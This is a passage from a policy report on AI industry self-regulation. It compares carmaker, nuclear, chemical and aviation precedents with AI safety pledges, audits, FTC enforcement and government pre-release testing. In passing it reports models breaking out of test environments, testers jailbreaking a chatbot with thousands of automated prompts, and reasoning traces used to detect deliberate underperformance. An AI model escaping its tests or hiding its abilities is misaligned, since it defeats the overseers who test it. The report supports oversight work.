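ACEA's members did better than their estimate for 2003 and then slowed down, cutting only 2.9 grams in the next three years. In 2008 they missed the target by 13 grams, having made about 70% of the promised cut. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, argues that the failure was already clear by 2006 and led directly to binding targets. It attributes the fuel-saving models of 2008 partly to the coming law and partly to record oil prices and new car taxes. If so, the agreement deserves less credit for its best year than the table suggests.

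Nobody knows what emissions would have been without the agreement. ACEA's opening offer gives a rough baseline, since the Commission thought the companies could reach 169 g/km by 2005 without special effort. Actual emissions that year were 161.1 g/km. The agreement may therefore have cut emissions by about 8 g/km by then, or less if ACEA had made its first offer deliberately unambitious.

The law that replaced the agreement closed the gap the carmakers had left open. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) required the industry average to fall to 130 g/km and gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. The Commission had to publish every manufacturer's result by name. From 2012, a manufacturer above its target paid €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A manufacturer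 five grams over, with a million cars counted, would owe €235 million.

Average CO2 emissions from new cars had fallen to 126.7 g/km by 2013, according to Zemo Partnership's *Car and van makers meeting CO2 emission targets ahead of schedule* (2014), and to 119.6 g/km in 2015, according to provisional figures in the European Commission's *Reported CO2 emissions from new cars continue to fall* (2016). The 2015 figure was 34 grams lower than seven years earlier, twice the reduction ACEA's members had achieved in the previous eight years. Some of that drop may not have occurred on the road, because these are laboratory results, and the regulation itself required the Commission to bring the test closer to cars' real emissions. Even so, individual targets backed by financial penalties seem to have worked better than a shared promise.

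### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. No law required them to, but a presidential commission was investigating the accident and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could close any of their plants.

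Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives the best-known explanation of why they did it. Each operator was hostage to the others, because a second serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. A company could not protect itself just by running its own reactors well, so it had to care about the worst operator in the country.

The operators also had a financial stake in each other's safety. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, points to the Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear liability law that in effect made the operators insure each other. A company that paid for better inspection of other operators was therefore reducing its own potential liability. Carmakers had no comparable financial reason to worry about Porsche's emissions.

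INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how the system worked after almost three decades. INPO had 27 members, including every company that operated a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Its teams visited each plant to observe the work, and companies lent them more than 600 staff for short assignments in 2006. Each plant received a written report and a numerical score. INPO kept both confidential, which probably made it easier for staff to speak openly, but neighbours had no way to judge whether their local plant was bad.

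If a company ignored a serious finding, INPO's chief executive went to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last step, INPO could suspend the company, which would have limited its ability to buy insurance. By 2007 INPO had never done this. The operators had also authorised INPO to show its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, so a bad report could cost a company money even though the public never saw it.

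INPO took time to establish this authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to the Washington think tank CSIS, and a review by senior executives gave INPO more power. Without that decision, INPO might have become another trade body whose advice members could ignore.

Nuclear plant performance improved a great deal. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. INPO reported these figures about its own members. Every operator belonged, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Operators also earn more when their plants rarely stop, so they would have wanted some of these improvements anyway.

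At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's peer inspectors saw performance decline but could not impose a loss as large as the one caused by the NRC's shutdown order. INPO concluded in December 1985 that the operator's performance was still declining, according to the activist group Three Mile Island Alert. The plant kept running until March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut over staff misconduct that included sleeping on duty. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a record $1.25 million fine, the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported.

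INPO and the NRC divided the work between them, with some friction. INPO urged plants to let NRC staff read its evaluations on site, and it promised to make sure that members reported defects as the law required. But it also defended its own role. In a letter to the NRC, INPO (1989) objected to the regulator using performance figures to compare plants and to pressure their owners.

Critics thought the regulator had given up too much. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the American watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had still not made. In 2002, corrosion turned up in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. INPO blamed the plant's weak safety culture, a problem INPO existed to prevent. Peer inspection did not catch everything, but the American nuclear industry has had no second accident like Three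 Mile Island, and the industry is the strongest example here of companies successfully policing one another.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried something similar with many more firms and weaker penalties. Its Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1985, the year after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies again feared that one firm's disaster would lead to harsh laws for all of them. The programme spread to 53 countries, and well over a hundred companies took part in the United States. They promised to keep improving their health, safety and environmental performance.

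The American trade association can expel a company that does not comply. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling judged that the programme had succeeded mainly through the informal pressure that executives of leading firms put on laggards at industry meetings.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of a voluntary programme in the chemical industry with non-members. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government whether or not their owners have joined, and allowed for each factory's size and line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and seem to have improved more slowly.

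Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Still, the result is hard to explain if peer pressure was enough. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing what it requires.

From 2005 the American association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. This made it harder to join and do nothing. However, certifying that a company has procedures for reducing emissions does not show that its emissions fell.

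### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The US government has great formal power over civil aviation, because an American airliner cannot enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. But the FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve technical data on its behalf. Since 1997 Boeing has been the only American maker of large airliners, and most of the people who understand a new Boeing aircraft work for Boeing.

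Delegated certification looked like a success for a long time. The oil spill commission praised it as a good example of industry and government sharing experts. In the 1950s there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year, and only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, which gave Boeing a strong commercial reason to improve safety. By 1991 there were four or five a year, although airlines were making ten to twenty times as many flights, so the accident rate per flight had fallen by more than 95%. Better engines and navigation must explain much of this fall, and nobody has isolated the contribution of delegated certification.

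Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a faulty reading. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

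The House of Representatives' transportation committee was harsher in its final report of September 2020. It found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, that some Boeing employees who represented the agency had failed to pass on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. That December, Congress passed a law that, among other changes, gave the FAA more control over who represents it inside a manufacturer.

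According to bargaining theory, the FAA should have been in a strong position because Boeing could not sell the aircraft without its approval. But the agency could make little use of that power while it did not know which part of the design to question. It also had no second American manufacturer to turn to for aircraft or an independent opinion.

### How far AI developers resemble these industries

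The nuclear arrangement worked best, and the most important difference was probably that each company faced consequences for its own poor performance. An inspector scored each plant, the insurer saw the reports, and the regulator could close the plant. The carmakers did much better once the law gave each of them a target and a penalty for missing it. Responsible Care began without such consequences, and its members did no better than outsiders. AI developers who sign a group pledge, such as the White House accord, are mostly in the position of the carmakers in 1998, before the law set individual targets and penalties.

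Some conditions for a nuclear-style arrangement exist in AI. There are few developers, they hold much of the expertise, and each could suffer if another caused a disaster. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the oil spill commission's view that an industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". Whether that holds for AI depends on whom the public blames. If people blame AI in general, developers depend on each other's safety much as nuclear operators did. If they blame one company, its customers may move to a rival, which then gains from the accident.

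Competition also gives AI developers more to lose by sharing information. American electricity companies mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so a plant that told others about a faulty valve was not helping a competitor. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, and a report on how a model escaped its restrictions may also reveal how the company built or trained it.

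AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's collective insurer, and American law does not require them to get a licence before releasing a model. A developer that falls short of its peers' expectations can therefore keep selling its models. An insurer that required inspections could change this without a new law, but only if developers needed insurance as much as nuclear operators do.

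AI inspectors are also much weaker than nuclear ones. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspector, had about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million in 2007, while CAISI has $10 million a year. The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a small public body relies on a manufacturer to identify what is new and dangerous in its own product.

An industry body may also find it hard to both inspect its members and lobby for them. INPO stays out of campaigns to promote nuclear power because it thinks they would damage its credibility. The American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for offshore drilling, spent years resisting a rule requiring every company to have a complete safety management system. It also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped to identify risks. The government announced the mandatory system only after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the oil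 spill commission noted. AI developers that want a credible joint safety body would have to fund one that inspects them but does not lobby for them.

Time is another difficulty. The carmakers had ten years to meet their target, and INPO took about five to establish its authority over operators whose reactors hardly changed in that time. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so an inspector that took five years to win their cooperation would start with systems several generations newer than those it was set up to examine.

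## Have developers kept the safety pledges they signed together?

By the end of 2024, the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had published evidence of keeping about half of what they promised. The later pledges are harder to judge. In Seoul in May 2024, each company agreed to write its own safety rules, so there is no common standard for judging them. The first deadlines under the September 2026 White House accord don't arrive until the end of that year.

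### Who wrote the pledges and what they contain

Seven companies signed the Biden administration's three-page document of commitments in July 2023, eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief needs to run a copy, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other commitments were to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

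Whether companies kept their pledges depended largely on which models the pledges covered. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, traces how that wording changed. In July the commitments covered only models more powerful than any yet released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company whose next model only matched its rivals' had no obligations for it. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one, which suited newcomers such as IBM and Salesforce that were not at the frontier. Other parts remained vague. For example, the companies "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, and Wang and colleagues questioned whether such broad promises mean anything.

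Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. They included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati companies as well as American ones. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* explains that the signatories promised to write policies setting out how they would assess risks and at what thresholds they would act on them. Each company was to publish its policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not bring a severe risk below its threshold. This promise made the Seoul pledge stricter on paper than the 2023 pledge, but each company chose its own thresholds and could set them so high that it never expected to have to stop.

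Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and a signatory, came up with the idea for the 2026 accord and wrote the first draft, according to reports by Semafor and Politico cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He had sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president. He then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

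If these reports are right, the accord looks more like the early self-restraint that Fleckinger and Glachant modelled than the usual bargain, in which a government makes demands and companies concede some of them. In that model, firms act before anyone asks, which weakens the case for a law.

Six executives signed with Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended the meeting but did not sign: Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all signed safety pledges in 2023.

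| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led the drafting | Biden administration | Host governments, with companies | Zuckerberg, according to press reports |
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16 at the summit | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models, guard them and report on them | Publish a safety policy and stop if risks stay too high | Four layers of controls and audits |
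| Left vague | What counts as enough | Where the thresholds lie | Who may audit, and against what standard |
| Deadline in the text | None | February 2025 for the policies | None |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

### The four layers of the 2026 accord

The companies' first promise is to put internal controls on their models. These controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The controls apply during training as well as after release. This extends the 2023 commitments, which were mainly about making products safe before public release. In the 2026 incidents, models broke out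 of test environments, so a check just before release would have come too late.

The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and any problems get fixed. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that many developers already had safety teams. The clause does not give the team the power to delay a launch, which would have been harder for companies to grant.

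The third layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides how the controls should operate, so an auditor could give a clean report to a weak control that works as designed. The accord also does not define independence, set qualifications for auditors, prescribe test methods or require companies to publish the results, according to the National Law Review.

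Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a possible case in which a developer hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls and agrees a narrow scope with it. The firm tests what it was hired to test and writes a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. The same firm may also have helped design the controls. Two developers could thus both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, work to published criteria and submit their own work to outside review. She runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the text does contain the gap she describes.

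The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and must ensure that the company fixes problems. A company has strong financial reasons to launch a model even when tests have left risks unresolved, and the committee lets staff and auditors raise those risks with directors who do not run the business day to day. The accord contains no rule on what directors must do with a bad report.

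Each signatory is separately responsible for all four layers. This is an advantage over the European carmakers' shared target, under which outsiders could not tell which company was falling short. But the advantage is mostly lost if only the company's own directors read the reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which has already raised antitrust questions. They could use these meetings to settle much of what the one-page text leaves open. The companies would then write the standards for their own audits, unless officials or outside experts join them.

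The text leaves room for later legislation, but the companies commit to the four layers whether or not a law requires them. In the models of voluntary agreements, firms accept a burden in return for avoiding a law. The government wrote no such concession into this deal, but Trump offered one in public. On the day of the signing, he promised never to stifle the technology and rejected calls for guardrails (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company that believed him had little to fear from refusing to sign, and therefore little reason to accept burdensome commitments.

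The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies again. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would have an internal team and an external auditor, and would announce how they would put the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA. These dates make it possible to identify a company that does nothing, but the reported terms included no penalty for missing them and no duty to publish an audit.

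### How well did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

In 2025, Wang and colleagues, from three universities, published the most detailed assessment. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. For instance, one promise about societal risks became four questions, including whether the company gives its trust and safety team real power and whether it takes steps to protect children. Applying the questions to sixteen companies required 480 judgements. Two researchers scored each one separately and agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest.

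A company got a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 points out of 30, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, did worst with 4.

| Company | Points out of 30 | Score | Signed the 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% | yes |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% | yes |
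| Google | 23 | 77% | yes |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% | no |
| Amazon | 20 | 67% | no |
| Meta | 20 | 67% | yes |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50% | yes |
| Apple | 4 | 13% | no |

The six highest-scoring companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The Forum's published guidance on carrying out voluntary commitments may have helped its members, but it is at least as likely that companies with large safety teams both join such bodies and score well. Several low scorers also build few models of their own, and some of the promises hardly applied to them.

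Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, with an average score of 17% and eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its company-level results imply at most 20.8%.) Only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the second-lowest average, 34%, and eight companies scored zero. This is more surprising, because a company that wants people to report flaws has good reason to advertise the reward.

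Two of the weakest results were for information sharing and red-teaming, which are among the promises that matter most to governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and they got it because each had signed a separate testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. The group pledge alone had produced no visible sharing. These two companies were also the only ones to show that their red-teaming covered every danger on the list, from biological weapons to models escaping control.

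By contrast, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, information they also use to sell them. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no such content and received full marks automatically. The other eight still averaged 84%, and many of them were following an existing industry standard.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly, so a company could have excellent security and still score zero for not disclosing it. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

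The study also cannot show that the pledge changed what companies did. They might have done much of this anyway, and nobody recorded what they were doing before they signed. *MIT Technology Review* had the same problem in 2024, when it asked the first seven signatories about their progress. According to a summary in the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear what the commitments had changed.

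The closest thing to a score for the Seoul pledge is a rating of the safety policies that companies wrote. SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed twelve of them in late 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. Companies rarely stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or which abilities in a model would make them pause. A company that publishes a poor policy has still kept its promise to publish one, so the low scores are better evidence of how little the pledge required than of how many companies broke it.

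### Promises that changed after the signing

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but didn't publish the model card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, until weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. This explanation was not very convincing, since the public could already use the model and Google had promoted it as its most intelligent yet. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises.

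OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no such document, saying that the model was not a frontier model and did not need one. OpenAI had a better case than Google, at least under the July 2023 commitments, because those applied only to models more powerful than any already released. But customers use many models slightly behind the frontier, and a company that decides for itself what counts as "frontier" can exempt any of them.

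In February 2026 Anthropic openly dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's version of the policies promised in Seoul, until a new version took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it made the change to avoid slowing its development.

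This is how a developer reasons in the waiting game described earlier, where the one that waits alone loses the most. All the Seoul signatories had promised to stop if risks stayed too high. If Anthropic had expected its competitors to do so, it would have had much less reason to drop its own pledge. Its decision therefore suggests that a leading developer did not think the group pledge would restrain the others. That September, Amodei argued that the whole industry should slow down, which is consistent with a company that is willing to wait only if its competitors do too.

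It would be harsh to call the change simply a broken promise, since Anthropic announced it and a pledge that a company can't realistically keep gives the public false comfort. But a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company. Competition was the most predictable reason to want out of the promise, and it was already fierce when Anthropic signed in Seoul.

### Are these pledges empty?

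Critics can argue that the 2026 accord added little, because the companies were already doing or had already promised some of what it contained, as Rugaber and colleagues noted. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told them he was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when the consequences of incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society, thought only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

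The companies' behaviour gives this view some support. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before it signed the accord, so the accord was not the reason. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two years after Seoul. Both companies seem to have acted more on their own view of their risks and competitors than on what they signed with others.

Defenders answer that pledges are quick and flexible, and let policymakers see how a rule works before writing it into law. Several people made this argument to Transformer about the 2023 commitments. The argument has some merit. The testing agreements of 2024 put the earlier promises about outside testing and information-sharing into practice for two companies. The Seoul pledge got a dozen companies to write down how they would handle severe risks, and legislators can now compare those documents and require the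 better parts.

The accord and legislation may also be influencing each other. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. But states had begun passing laws with similar requirements before Trump's lunch. The executives who signed the accord must have known about those laws, and may have been endorsing rules they expected to face anyway.

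The National Law Review argues that the accord's design has a practical advantage. A law that prescribed how to build a safe model could be out of date within months, whereas one that required controls, an outside test and a board that reads the results would last longer. If Congress took that route, it could add the missing rules on auditors and disclosure. Until then, the accord's value depends on whether companies hire auditors who are able and allowed to find serious problems.

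A broken pledge can still be useful because it leaves a record of what the company promised. Wang and colleagues could give Apple 4 points out of 30 only because Apple had signed a pledge. They recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies report publicly on their progress, for example after six months. Signatories of the 2026 accord could do this without waiting for a law. A company that is confident in its controls would lose little by publishing the auditor's name and the scope of the audit.

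### Can a regulator enforce a voluntary promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A deceptive practice is, roughly, a misleading claim that would matter to a reasonable customer, whether or not the law required the company to make it. The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It could do the same to a company that advertised a safety pledge and then broke it.

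Some of the signatories' statements might qualify. Zuckerberg wrote after the signing that the controls and audits should give people more confidence that the technology "will work as intended". If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC would have a fairly simple case.

Most broken promises would be harder to pursue. It is difficult to prove that a company lacks "robust" controls when nobody has defined the word. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did, and then customers are no longer misled about its future conduct. The threat of enforcement therefore works best against specific promises that a company quietly ignores, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their next pledge vague.

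Even a successful case may not lead directly to a fine. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties. But a first deceptive claim usually leads to an order requiring the company to change its behaviour, with penalties if it breaks the order. An order could still turn a loose public promise into a legal duty for that one company.

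The FTC could test these ideas in a current investigation. On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, it confirmed that it had opened an inquiry that summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers and came as Anthropic and OpenAI were disclosing their testing incidents. Nobody has reported that it is about the accord, which is too recent for anyone to have broken.

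On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI information demands, each more than 50 pages long, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The agency wanted marketing materials as well as documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inclusion of marketing materials suggests that investigators want to compare what the companies told customers with what happened inside the companies. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

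The inquiry also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies used to analyse their incidents. An outside evaluator's files may show whether a developer knew about a problem that it did not mention to customers. This could matter for the accord, because a developer that expects the FTC to read those files may be more cautious in choosing its evaluator and the scope of the work.

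Anthropic applied to list its shares on the day the demand for testimony became public, and its filing warned investors that the inquiry could be expensive and force changes to the design of its models. This is a more concrete threat than anything in the accord, although a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of.

It is unclear whether the FTC will use its power. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies should answer for harm their chatbots do. He has also said that records of the incidents showed systems following their instructions and not acting on their own, which would make it harder for a developer to blame the system. But Ferguson helps lead Trump's new AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as aimed more at American industry leadership than at regulation. By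 4 November the FTC had not announced any action against Anthropic or OpenAI or set a date for the testimony.

State governments can use their own consumer laws without waiting for the FTC. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, arguing that ChatGPT harms minors. Their case also does not depend on a pledge that developers signed together, but it will force OpenAI to defend its safety claims in court, whatever the FTC decides.

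## On what terms do government testers see models before release?

By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared information with the US government, both under separate testing agreements. Such agreements determine what testers receive. Governments and companies disclose few details, so outsiders must infer the terms from announcements, press reports and published test results.

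### What the two sides negotiate

Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so testers must settle which version they will see. An early version leaves time for repairs but may lack abilities that later training adds. The final version has those abilities, but by then the company has usually chosen a launch date, which leaves less time for repairs. According to NIST's August 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the first American agreements gave the US centre access to "major new models". The announcement did not define "major", so a developer could argue that an upgrade to an existing model did not count. Companies have also tried to keep some development work out of the talks. In 2026 they reportedly persuaded the White House to let them run A/B tests, which compare two variants of a product, without interference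 (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*).

Testers need the safeguards on for some tests and off for others. With the safeguards on, they learn how hard it is for an ordinary user to get dangerous help. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a system that refused a question about a lethal chemical mixture. UK AISI staff then sent it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

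In late 2026, UK AISI tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, and they broke into a simulated company network that had no human defenders, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A tester with only the public version might have seen refusals and learned little about the models' hacking ability. NIST says that the US centre "frequently" gets models without full safeguards, but not that it always does, so companies may still decide for each model whether to provide such a version.

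The number of days matters less for some tests than for others. GPT-6.2 Astra finished the British test in just over five hours, though the test had taken five months to design, build and secure. A tester with a good stock of existing tests can therefore do a lot within the 30-day maximum set by the American order of June 2026. But the two models also carried out original security research on their own, which the institute had never seen a model do, and it called its results a floor for what the models could do. Testers need extra days mainly to follow up surprises like this, which negotiators can't plan for when they draft an agreement.

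Testers may also ask for a model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before answering. These can help show whether a model was unable to do a task or avoided doing it. Developers have reason to guard them, because a competitor could learn from them how to train a similar model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Time with the developer's staff can be just as useful, because an engineer who explains how a safeguard works can save testers days of guessing. The AI Security Institute says its specialists work closely with developers on weaknesses in safeguards.

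Both sides have good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed report on how to defeat a safeguard is useful to criminals until the company fixes it, and the New York Times agreed not to name the system that gave the chemical instructions. But the rules for testing can be secret too. The White House did not publish the testing framework it completed in August 2026, so only the participating companies know the details, according to *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the institute, points out that the public would not know if a company were building or testing something harmful.

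Developers care most about whether a bad test result can delay a launch, and on paper the agreements give testers no power to delay one. The American agreements of 2024 were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). At the start of that year, Britain had no policy to stop a company from releasing a model that British testers found risky.

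A government can still ask a developer to limit a model's release. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios relied on one unnamed source and called the request the first of its kind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff in a memo that a limited rollout was planned. The administration cited security concerns, but Axios did not tie the request to a particular test result. Still, a developer that shares a model early now has to consider that officials may try to restrict it, whatever the agreement says.

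### Britain's access since Bletchley

Several companies volunteered for British testing after the Bletchley summit in November 2023, but their promise did not settle most of these terms. The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, citing the Financial Times, reports that early in 2024 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the new institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks. The institute had started with models that were already available, but it also had access to at least one unreleased model, Google's Gemini Ultra.

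The institute's access later improved greatly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, though it had no legal power to demand a model. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

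Anthropic then launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute. It was the first time the company had left the British testers out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes from the letter.

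| Model | Did UK AISI have it before release? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, early 2024 | Yes | Financial Times, relayed by The Verge Today |
| Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, by June 2026 | Yes | A British minister, in Hansard |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No | The institute's director, quoted by Mint |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | The institute's director, quoted by Mint |
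| GPT-6.2 Astra, by December 2026 | Tested, but possibly after release | The institute, reported by The Jakarta Post |

Most of these statements come from the institute or its government, and both want the arrangement to look successful. Readers also cannot tell from the statements how many requests companies turned down.

In his letter, de Zoete argued that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". He in effect treated the developers as interchangeable, but a test of OpenAI's safeguards does not reveal flaws in Anthropic's.

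### The American agreements

When the US institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, it planned to advise OpenAI and Anthropic on safety improvements "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart. The two institutes had a separate agreement to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. So at that time a developer could reasonably expect its talks with one government to help in those with the other.

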